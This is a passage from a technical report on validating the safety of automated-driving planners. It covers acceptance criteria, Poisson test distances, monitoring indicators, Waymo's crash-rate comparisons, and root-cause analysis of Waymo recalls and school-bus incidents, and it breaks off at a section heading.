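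Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a person commits careless driving if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. Judges and juries apply that standard to one piece of driving at a time, and they can convict someone for a poor choice of speed as well as for slow braking. The 2024 Act uses nearly the same words to describe a level of safety, which is harder to judge from a single event.

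Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, in a report for the Department for Transport, recommend detailed outcome measures that developers could use in different ODDs and report to the government and the public. They also recommend more research on how to explain the benchmark to people. Such measures would show how a fleet performs over time, but a fleet can be safer than careful drivers on average and still have a collision that any careful driver would have avoided.

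## How many failures an approved system may have

Whoever approves a driverless fleet therefore has to decide beforehand how much harm to tolerate. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that this amount cannot be zero, because a vehicle in open traffic carries some residual risk even when it behaves as its developers specified. Approvals often express the tolerated harm as a rate, such as one injury per so many miles. A rate can cover a collision that nobody could predict, but it is less clear whether it can cover a failure that the developer has identified and could repair.

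### From a tolerable rate to a test distance

ISO 21448 calls the tolerated level of risk the acceptance criterion. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) traces how the standard derives a validation target from this criterion. A developer uses the target to argue that the system meets the criterion. The target might be a number of miles driven without a failure, or a pass mark in simulation.

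The standard lists principles for choosing a rate but doesn't set one. The new system should be at least as good as the existing one, prevent more harm than it causes (a positive risk balance), or add little to the lowest natural death rate in the population. Another principle is that the developer should reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These principles can lead to different conclusions about the same planner. For example, suppose a planner halves injuries but has a weakness that a cheap update would remove. It has a positive risk balance, but its risk is not as low as reasonably practicable until the developer ships the update.

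Under the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for bringing a system to market. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre cautions in its guidance that this figure comes from overall accident data and does not reflect careful drivers. It also suggests making the criteria stricter over time and notes that people accept crashes by automated vehicles less readily than crashes by conventional ones.

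To turn a rate into a distance, a developer usually assumes that failures happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate λ per mile. Over n miles the expected number of failures is λn, and the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k of them:

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

The probability of no failures is therefore e^(−λn). The developer wants a system that only just exceeds the accepted rate to have no more than a 5% chance of passing, so it sets e^(−λn) = 0.05 and solves for the distance:

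n = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

If the criterion is one event per million miles, the car has to drive about 3 million miles without an event. The developer can instead plan a longer test that allows some failures, at the same 95% confidence:

| Failures allowed | Test distance | Chance that a system twice as good as required passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million miles | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 million miles | 31% |
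| 2 | 6.3 million miles | 39% |
| 3 | 7.8 million miles | 46% |

The zero-failure test is the shortest, but it rejects most systems that fail at half the allowed rate. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system is unacceptable.

The developer has to choose the number of allowed failures before the test starts. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that a developer whose zero-failure test ends in a failure cannot just keep driving and, depending on how severe the failure could be, must change the system and start a new test. If a developer instead extends the test to 4.7 million miles after one failure in 3 million, a system exactly at the accepted failure rate gets two chances to pass, and its total probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

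For rare harms, the distances become impractical. To support the EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule requires 30 million hours of driving without a death. Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is 18 million hours at an assumed average of 15 mph. Even if no one had died, that would be too little driving to support the figure.

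### Shortening the test

Developers can test for an event that happens more often than the harm and sometimes leads to it. An annex to ISO 21448 gives the example of a car whose automatic emergency braking activates needlessly, which can cause the car behind to hit it. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the calculation, in which such false braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions among human drivers.

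In an invented example, people drive 500 billion kilometres a year and have 250,000 rear-end collisions, or one per 2 million kilometres. A safety factor of 2 lowers the acceptable rate to one per 4 million kilometres, and the zero-failure test must then cover 12 million kilometres. But most false braking does no harm. If a car is close behind in one case out of ten, and one in four of those drivers fails to stop, only 1 false braking in 40 ends in a collision. The developer could then accept one false braking per 100,000 kilometres and test for 300,000 kilometres.

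Putze and colleagues object that the annex treats such proportions as facts about traffic, when they depend on the system. A car that mostly uses motorways will have different traffic behind it from one that mostly uses side streets. The annex also considers one dangerous behaviour at a time, although several can cause the same injury. If false braking and late merging each receive the full allowance for rear-end collisions, the approved system could cause twice the harm that the limit was meant to allow.

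A developer can also measure how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the planner fails when it does. If each estimate holds with 97.5% confidence, their product holds with at least 95%. The Joint Research Centre describes further methods, such as replaying recorded trips with the new software and weighting simulated scenarios by how often they occur. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, found gaps or serious shortcomings in all of them, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

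### When the count contradicts the accepted rate

After release, the Poisson formula can show that an accepted rate was wrong. Suppose the approval allowed for one failure of a certain kind per million miles, and the fleet has since driven 2 million miles. The developer should expect two failures, but seven have occurred. If the accepted rate were correct, the chance of seven or more would be

1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5! + 2⁶/6!) ≈ 0.0045

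or about 1 in 220. The developer can no longer say that the approval covers these failures, because the approval was for a system that fails less often. The count does not reveal the reason. The planner may have become worse, the cars may be meeting the difficult situation more often, or the estimate at release may have been too optimistic.

This calculation can raise false alarms and can miss failure rates that are too high. A developer that tracks 100 kinds of failure and expects two of each has about a 36% chance of finding seven or more of at least one kind by luck alone. It should therefore set its thresholds in advance or check a surprising count against data from new miles. If the true rate is double the accepted one and the developer investigates only at six or more failures, it has a 79% chance of seeing too few to investigate in the first 2 million miles.

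### What a low total can hide

A planner can meet its overall criterion and still be dangerous in one situation. Putze and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 requires both that the residual risk be below the acceptance criteria and that there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". Abbaspour and colleagues describe how developers break the overall criteria down into a validation target for each class of scenario.

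Some failures do not affect the crash rate. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so counting injuries would not have revealed the problem. An approval based only on injury rates would allow the behaviour until a child was hurt.

Harm can also fall on a group too small to affect the average. In an invented example, human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians, two of them wheelchair users, over the distance a fleet has driven. The fleet injured 20, seven of them wheelchair users. It injured 80% fewer pedestrians overall but more than three times as many wheelchair users. The chance of seven or more such injuries by luck is again 0.0045, but the chance of finding an excess like this is higher if the developer searched through many groups.

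New software can hide behind the record of old software, as in this constructed example:

| | Miles | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier releases | 100 million | 50 | 0.50 |
| New release | 2 million | 5 | 2.50 |
| Whole fleet | 102 million | 55 | 0.54 |

The fleet's average crash rate has hardly changed, although the new release crashes five times as often as the old ones. At the old rate, the new release would be expected to have one crash in 2 million miles, and the chance of five or more would be about 0.004. The developer can do this calculation only if it counts the new release separately.

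### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a software release is ready. The criteria combine rates with reviews of individual problems. For example, Waymo uses real and simulated collisions and near misses to predict the new release's collisions per million miles at each level of severity, then compares these rates with a human benchmark. Waymo also tests the release in conflicts that other road users start, using NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, as one benchmark. It grades these tests by group, so a release can do worse than NIEON in one scenario and still pass.

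Compliance with traffic rules has its own targets, such as a maximum rate of violations per mile or a success rate per encounter. Engineers also rate each reported bug individually by the worst injury it could plausibly cause, and track any risk above "very low" until it is resolved. Other criteria cover cybersecurity, cars that block traffic, and scenarios with a high potential for injury.

The specialists responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior managers, which drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides, and it can approve the release with restrictions, by capping the total miles, dividing them unevenly among cities, excluding a condition such as dense fog, or introducing the software in stages. Expected harm is the rate multiplied by the distance, so if a release might cause one injury per million miles, a cap of 500,000 miles holds the expected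 number to half an injury while the company gathers evidence.

No criterion outranks the others, and a release seldom fails on one measure alone, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. This gives the board room for judgement and makes its decisions hard to check from outside. Waymo does not publish the numerical targets in this paper, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation with two expected failures and seven observed ones. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators still have to agree on minimum benchmarks, and Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide readiness.

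The twelve criteria, which included compliance with traffic rules, also did not prevent the school-bus failures. Waymo released the software behind those failures in August 2025, a few months after it published the paper. One lapse does not discredit the process, but it shows why release decisions need to be checked against how the cars then behave.

### Indicators that an assumption has failed

In UL 4600, a safety performance indicator is a measurement, with a threshold, that tests a claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold means the claim may be false, even if there has been no crash. Betschinske and colleagues explain that monitoring after release under ISO 21448 includes checking whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate. The new UN rules also require continuous monitoring, according to UN News.

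For a driverless taxi, a developer might use indicators like these:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Result that contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The planner enters at most 1 in 10,000 closed lanes | Entries per closure encountered | 2 entries in 500 closures |
| The fleet meets about 500 closures a week | Closures encountered per week | 5,000 in one week |
| Forecasts keep cars out of nine tenths of heavy rain | Share of heavy rain in which cars drive | One third |

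In a week with 500 closures, the developer should expect 0.05 entries into closed lanes. The chance of two or more is about 0.0012, so two entries in a week are enough to reject the claimed rate, even if both are harmless. If roadworks increase and the fleet meets 5,000 closures a week, a planner that meets the claimed rate will still enter, on average, ten times as many closed lanes as the approval assumed.

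The first of these indicators requires a count of closures encountered, which Waymo's recall filings do not include. Favarò and colleagues describe a field safety programme that watches for new or previously unaccepted risks and can suspend the service, but they do not publish its thresholds. An indicator also tests only the claims written in the safety case, so if the safety case contains nothing about school buses, there is no threshold for them.

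### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The strongest evidence that a driverless fleet can have a low overall rate comes from Waymo. Its public safety data covers 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, and Waymo reports these crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
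| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |

In September 2026 Waymo extended the record to 270 million miles, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death and again 82% fewer injury crashes. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using crash records from the counties where it operates, rather than a national average, and weights those records by where its cars drive. It assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower.

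The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it rests on about 3 crashes, compared with the 50 the benchmark predicts. Three crashes are compatible with an underlying average of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could be between 82% and 99%, before allowing for any error in the benchmark.

The benchmark also describes average drivers, whereas the UN rules set a competent and careful driver as the minimum. Waymo explains that it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody can count the miles they drive. To match Waymo's 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, careful drivers would need a rate 5.5 times lower than the average driver's.

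The data also cannot be fully adjusted for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmarks exclude freeways, so they provide no comparison for the problems with closed freeway lanes that led to two of Waymo's recalls.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison covering 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over those miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% against people driving the newest cars, which often have automatic braking, so new safety equipment explains little of Waymo's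 advantage.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines the mix of crash types in driverless operation from 2021 to 2024. It covers every company that reports crashes to the federal government, but because it uses no mileage data, it cannot show whether any company crashes less often than people do. As in Waymo's results, intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

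The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. Inattentive drivers behind may be at fault in many of them, but a planner that brakes unexpectedly would produce the same pattern, so an assessor should ask how often the Waymo car was in front and why it was slowing.

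### Whether a good average excuses a known failure

Waymo cited its average safety record when California barred it from the freeways, and the argument is serious. Waymo estimates that its cars avoid about three injury crashes per million miles. If passengers drive themselves instead, a regulator who suspends a city service for one failure may cause more injuries than the failure would. The injuries that the service prevents count, even though the people spared never learn of them.

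But this is an argument against stopping the whole service, and a developer can usually correct a failure while the service keeps running. Waymo did so when it changed how its cars treat school buses. If a repair is available at reasonable cost, the average gives no reason to leave the failure in place, and the principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable calls for the repair. Fairness also matters, because the person who benefits from fewer crashes at intersections is usually not the construction worker in the closed lane, who never agreed to the exchange.

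Favarò and colleagues argue that approval needs evidence of both average safety and acceptable behaviour in single events, and call choosing between them a "false choice". They are right about approval, and ISO 21448's two conditions have the same effect. Their answer is less helpful when the two kinds of evidence conflict, as with a fleet that has an excellent crash rate but keeps entering closed lanes. They leave such cases to the Safety Board's judgement.

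Under the EU regulation, an authority that approves a vehicle deems the residual risk acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life. The manufacturer therefore cannot use the accepted rate to excuse failures it discovers later.

The average is still needed to judge the repair. A planner that slows down whenever it suspects roadworks may enter fewer closed lanes but be hit from behind more often. If an update prevented one injury in a closed lane but caused three in rear-end collisions, it would make the fleet less safe. The developer should then look for another repair, such as advance notice of closures, or keep the cars off roads with roadworks until it finds one.

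## Finding the cause of a planner failure

To choose between such repairs, a developer has to know why the planner entered the closed lane. Investigators can rarely find the reason from video of the event or counts of similar events, so they change one thing at a time in the recorded data and check whether the planner's choice changes.

These experiments need detailed records. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, NHTSA asked for the exact software version in each incident and whether any part of the system was running in a degraded state. It also asked for video synchronised with the paths the software had planned for the car and predicted for other road users. Without the predicted paths, an outsider can see that a car drove off but not whether the software expected the bus to move.

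In a constructed example, a driverless car travelling at 8 metres per second comes up behind a parked van on a two-lane street. It crosses the centre line to pass, and an oncoming cyclist has to brake hard. Passing takes 4 seconds, in which the car covers 32 metres. When the car pulled out, the cyclist was 50 metres away and riding at 6 metres per second, and would cover 24 metres in that time. Together they would cover 56 metres, more than the distance between them, so the car should have waited behind the van.

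### Replaying the log

The investigator first replays the recorded inputs through the same software release. If the planner passes the van every time, on any computer, the failure is systematic in the sense of ISO 26262, and a random hardware failure is an unlikely cause.

If the planner waits in the replay, the cause may be something the replay does not reproduce, such as an overloaded computer, a failed memory chip, or messages between parts of the software arriving in a different order. All of these suggest a fault. But a planner that samples possible paths at random can also choose differently from one run to the next, so the investigator has to replay the log many times. If the planner passes the van in 4 of 100 replays, the software is working as built and has about a 4% chance of making this mistake in this scene.

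Replay alone cannot separate a coding error from a badly set cost or a gap in the training data, because it reproduces all three equally well. It also stops being realistic once the replayed car leaves the real car's path, because the camera images then show the street from the wrong place and the recorded cyclist brakes for a car that is no longer there. To go further, the investigator needs a simulator, which can introduce errors of its own. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a project that searches for bugs in driving software by generating simulated scenes, traced one failure to the simulator CARLA, which had not properly applied the control commands it received from Autoware, an open-source driving program.

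### Replacing perception with the true scene

Next, the investigator corrects the scene description given to the planner. People can label the recording by hand, with the advantage of seeing what happened afterwards. Suppose the software estimated the cyclist's speed at 3 metres per second when it was really 6. If the planner waits when the investigator enters 6, the wrong estimate was necessary for the failure. This is evidence of a performance insufficiency in perception, or of a fault if the estimate came from something like a misaligned camera.

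If the planner still passes the van when given the correct speed, the cause is in the planner, for instance in its cost function, rules, training or path search.

The same replacement works for prediction, which sits between perception and planning. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform. A car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake, because the prediction software wrongly forecast that the other vehicle would move into its way. A filter that should have removed only the lane-change paths of nearby vehicles was also removing valid paths along their own lane. The repair changed one condition in a module of more than 29,000 lines. Although the planner looked too timid, this was a fault in the prediction software, because the filter did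 not do what its developers intended.

A planner that chooses correctly once its input is corrected may still be at fault. If its specification required it to tolerate errors of up to 3 metres per second in other road users' speeds, and the original error was within that limit, the planner failed too. An end-to-end model may have no list of objects to correct, in which case the investigator can only alter the images and see whether the steering changes.

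### Varying the scene and the release

Small changes to the scene can identify the triggering condition. Suppose the planner requires at least 5 metres between the car and the cyclist when the car is back in its lane. With s as the cyclist's estimated speed, it passes the van whenever

50 − 32 − 4s ≥ 5

which means whenever s is 3.25 metres per second or less. The logged estimate of 3 was just low enough. The investigator then moves the simulated cyclist a metre sideways, out from behind the van, and the estimate rises to 6. The triggering condition is therefore a cyclist whom the van partly hides. Some tools automate this search. According to Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, a system called ROCAS narrows down causes by running a scenario repeatedly while changing the software's settings and the physical conditions.

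The size of the failing region also helps identify the cause. If the planner passes the van for any cyclist between 30 and 55 metres away, even when given correct speeds, a rule or cost term is probably wrong, which supports classifying the failure as a specification insufficiency. If the failure disappears when any object moves by ten centimetres, it may be a quirk of the trained model, and one extra training example might remove it without making the model more reliable. Neither result measures how often the fleet meets partly hidden cyclists, so the developer has to count that separately.

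The investigator can also run the log through earlier releases. If the behaviour changed only once, the investigator can search 64 releases in six runs by testing the middle one and discarding half each time. If an older release estimated the cyclist's speed at 5.5 metres per second and waited, a later change caused the planner to pass the van. The search gives good evidence of which change started the failures, but that change may not be a mistake, because it may have exposed an older weakness. If every release passes the van, the weakness is old, and the developer has to explain why its tests did not find it.

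Seegers and colleagues built an automated investigator for driverless mining trucks that included a check for recent changes that might have caused the failure. In 12 past incidents, this check found evidence of such a change only once, and the engineers who reviewed that explanation rejected it. The check searched the code history but didn't run the old releases, so a full comparison that ran them might have found more.

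### Checking an optimiser

Where the planner minimises a cost, the investigator can calculate the cost of the path it chose and of the path it should have chosen, using the planner's own cost function. Suppose the planner still passes the van when it has the correct speed. Three results are possible:

| Cost of passing | Cost of waiting | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 60 | The search missed a path that the cost function prefers |
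| 45 | 60 | The cost function prefers the wrong path |
| 75 | Not allowed | A constraint ruled out waiting |

If the search missed the better path, the investigator reruns it with ten seconds of computing time instead of a tenth of a second. If it now finds the better path, the time limit was too short, which is a performance insufficiency. But if a tenth of a second is normally enough and another program was using the computer's time, the cause is probably a fault. If the search still fails, it may have settled on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall. Starting the search from a different initial path can reveal this. If the planner scores a fixed set of candidate paths, waiting may not have been among them.

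If the cost function prefers the wrong path, that points to a specification insufficiency, unless a cost in the code differs from its specified value, which is a fault. The same applies to a wrong constraint, such as a rule against stopping near a junction that nobody meant to apply to a car behind a parked van. These comparisons do not show that a different cost would be better overall. Raising the cost of passing until the car waits in this case might leave it stuck behind parked vans elsewhere.

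### Searching the training data

A learned planner has no cost table to inspect, but the investigator can look for similar scenes in its training data and see what the drivers did. If only three scenes have a partly hidden cyclist, the data probably covers the situation too thinly. As with the dusk recordings, thin coverage is a fault if the developer had specified more such scenes and a specification insufficiency if it had not. If there are hundreds of these scenes and the drivers waited in nearly all of them, the model had good examples and still erred, which supports a performance insufficiency. If the drivers usually went ahead, perhaps because they could see over the van, the planner may have copied behaviour that was safe for them but unsafe for a car with lower cameras.

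The search alone cannot prove that the data caused the error. The developer also has to add the missing scenes, retrain the model, and check that the error disappears without new ones appearing. The search results also depend on how the program measures similarity. If it compares the model's summaries of each scene, and those summaries contain little information about partly hidden cyclists, the search will miss many of the scenes that matter.

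### Whether a better action was available

An investigator also has to check whether the car could have done better. A program can try every combination of braking and steering that the car could physically perform, starting from each tenth of a second before the event. It should use only what the sensors could have detected at each starting point, because a plan that avoids a cyclist the sensors could not yet detect is no evidence against the planner.

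Suppose a cyclist was visible from 4 seconds before a collision, and the car could have avoided it by braking as late as 1.5 seconds before. The system had 2.5 seconds in which it could have acted safely and did not, so the collision was a failure of the system. If the last chance to brake came before the cyclist was visible, no planner could have avoided the collision once the cyclist appeared, which supports treating it as residual risk. The investigator still has to ask whether the car had approached too fast, as NHTSA is doing in the Santa Monica case. A program may also find a swerve so precise that no competent driver would attempt it, so a regulator would not always demand an action that was available.

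### A towed truck and a utility pole

Two recalls from 2024 show how these tests apply to real failures. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit it from behind at low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), for a recall of 444 vehicles.

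In the second collision, another car with the same software made the same mistake in almost the same situation, so a broken sensor on one car was an unlikely explanation. A towed vehicle normally follows the one in front, but this pickup and the vehicle towing it persistently faced different directions. Waymo concluded that this mismatch had caused its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

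This looks like a performance insufficiency in prediction, with the angled pickup as the triggering condition. Given the pickup's actual path instead of the predicted one, the planner would presumably have avoided it. But the pickup was in the car's lane, and the car kept measuring the pickup's position. The planner could have given less weight to a forecast that was repeatedly wrong, and if no requirement called for this, there was also a specification insufficiency. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank, so the filing does not confirm either explanation.

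The other recall followed a collision on 21 May 2024, when an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road. The map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The perception system had given the pole a low damage score, apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. Finally, the pole was in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that would have made the car steer away.

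Because all four were necessary, correcting any one of them in a replay would prevent the collision. An investigator who corrected only the damage score would blame perception, and one who corrected only the map would blame the map. Waymo corrected both in all 672 vehicles. It said the map update made the map meet Waymo's own specifications near poles, so the missing edge was probably a fault. The low score looks more like a performance insufficiency. The planner may have worked exactly as designed when it steered towards an object that perception had scored as harmless.

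### How Waymo found the school-bus problem

The school-bus recall, 25E084, is harder to classify. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the rule that made cars move out of a priority vehicle's way predated the problem. The rule made cars drive on past stopped school buses only after the August 2025 release changed the software's predictions.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the event, which led to no citation. In October Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour while analysing a rise in the rate of such passes, and they developed a software change. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

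The new predictions caused this behaviour only in combination with a rule that ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped. An engineer who only compared releases would have blamed the predictions alone. Waymo changed the ranking, which was probably the safer repair because any later change in prediction could have activated the old rule again. The November release also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so comparing it with the previous release does not show how much the new ranking achieved by itself.

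NHTSA had by then begun its own inquiry, PE25013, after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that, on 22 September, approached the right side of a bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

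Waymo first gave a different explanation for the Atlanta event. A spokesperson said in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* that the car had approached from an angle where it could not see the flashing lights and the stop sign. Replacing the perception output with the true scene would test this. If the car then stayed put, the cause was what it could see, and if it still drove on, the cause was the ranking or the predictions. The Atlanta event happened on the same day as the first event in the recall report, but Waymo has not said publicly whether they were the same event.

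### Passes after the fix

*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo (Topka, 2025), reports that the Austin school district in Texas had documented 19 passes by 20 November. Waymo's recall report linked only 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. At least seven of Austin's passes therefore had another cause, did not lead to a citation, or had not yet been linked to the defect by Waymo's engineers. The schools' totals may also include passes from before the August release spread. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025.

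School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's lawyer complained of five illegal passes after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the update then, so cars with the old software could have made those five passes. But if every car had the update by 17 November, as Waymo reported, the old software cannot explain the violations of 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

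In early December the district had also lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars, but more violations followed. Such a test is useful for collecting images of different buses and their lights, but a parking lot lacks the traffic that may have caused the software to classify a car as being in the way.

Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA replaced PE25013 with a recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the public summary lists eight citations from Austin but marks the total number of incidents as confidential. NHTSA must have counted a different set of incidents than the Austin district did, since 19 of the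 24 passes the district had recorded by mid-January came before 20 November.

If most of the passes came after the fix, that is strong evidence that the fix did not end the behaviour, but weak evidence that it had no effect. For example, if cars passed 10 buses in the 9 weeks before the fix and 15 in the 35 school weeks after it, 60 per cent of the passes came after the fix, yet the weekly rate fell from 1.1 to 0.4. The fleet also grew, so the best measure would be passes per stopped bus encountered. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked for the number of these encounters for every vehicle.

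Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, at least in Austin, where all 519 buses have cameras that record passing cars, but in a city without such cameras a car can pass a bus without being cited. Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and supported further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026)).

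Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the company was confident its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Waymo's cars accounted for 24 of the more than 7,000 violations that Austin had issued, but these counts, too, leave out the number of encounters per driver. An assistant chief of the school district's police focused on repeat violations, noting that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. The same planner drives every Waymo car, and it kept repeating the mistake.

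### The wrong answer from remote staff

At least one pass after the fix had a cause partly outside the car. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise cars from a distance. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

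Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit. The human drivers' violations do not excuse the car, but they suggest that other drivers' behavior was a poor guide in this scene. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered wrongly. The agent may have had a poor view or too little time, or may have been asked a misleading question.

The cause an investigation finds may depend on where it starts. A replay that includes the agent's answer would show the planner working as designed. If the agent had answered "Yes" instead of "No", the car would presumably have stayed stopped, which would make the wrong answer a necessary cause. But that doesn't explain why the car needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight, or why one wrong answer was enough to send it past the bus.

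### Classifying the school-bus failures

Waymo did not report a fault as ISO 26262 defines the term. But it left the cause blank on this form too, and the new prediction method could contain a coding error. An assessor would need the method's written requirements and code to rule that out.

The new ranking is the best evidence of a specification insufficiency, since it implies that the earlier ranking did not describe the required behaviour correctly, even if the code implemented it perfectly. The triggering condition was the encounter with a stopped bus, not the August release, which was a development change that made the old weakness matter.

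There was probably a performance insufficiency as well. A car waiting for a bus to finish loading children is usually not blocking it, so the judgement that it was is often wrong. To test this, an engineer could replay the events with the old ranking but set the predicted intention of the bus to staying. If the car then waited, the wrong prediction was also necessary for the failure. ISO/PAS 8800 would apply if a trained model made the prediction, which is likely given how Waymo describes its software. Waymo has published nothing that shows whether the root cause lay in that model's data, design or requirements.

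The public evidence is not enough to classify most of the passes after the fix, which may have several causes. One possible cause is weak recognition of the bus's signals, which would be a performance insufficiency. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) reports that Waymo said it was reviewing data it had collected with the district on "various light patterns and conditions", and the car in January had sent a query about the signals. In the pass of 19 December, however, video showed the car slowing without fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed, and the recall report describes the original defect in similar terms. An outsider cannot tell from the video whether the old problem survived the update or a new one caused the same behavior.

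In the January event, the remote agent's mistake was not a fault in the planner. If the design let a single remote answer override signals that the car might have recognised, the insufficiency was in the specification of the whole system. More training data for the planner would then not be enough, and Waymo would have to change the remote procedure.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026 and later added another case, from 25 March, of a Waymo vehicle illegally passing a school bus in Austin (Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026)). CBS News reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, or until early 2027. In the commentary *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Koopman expects it to take 12 to 24 months and thinks the December recall did not completely fix the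 problem. Waymo and the two agencies hold the logs that would establish the causes.

### What studies of driving bugs found

To study causes more systematically, researchers mostly use open-source software, where anyone can read the code and its repairs. Seegers and colleagues cite a study in which Garcia and colleagues sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware into 13 root causes, across parts from perception to control. Timperley and colleagues examined 221 bugs in seven robotics systems and found that failures often involved several communicating parts even when the repair changed a single file.

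Zheng and colleagues report that studies of Apollo and Autoware found planning to be the main source of failures, largely because of bugs in the software that optimises a car's path and speed. These bugs rarely crash the program. Instead, the car drives badly, so there is usually no error message to follow. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a review of the research, adds that small errors in earlier parts of the software often become visible only in later parts. Most parts also run in every scenario, so a list of the code that ran during a failure narrows the search very little.

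These studies count repairs to public code. Sparse training data or an overlooked requirement may never be reported as a bug, so the figures do not measure what share of planner failures are faults. The studies do support replacing perception and prediction before attributing a failure to the planner, since failures often become visible in a different component from the one where they began.

### Automated root-cause analysis

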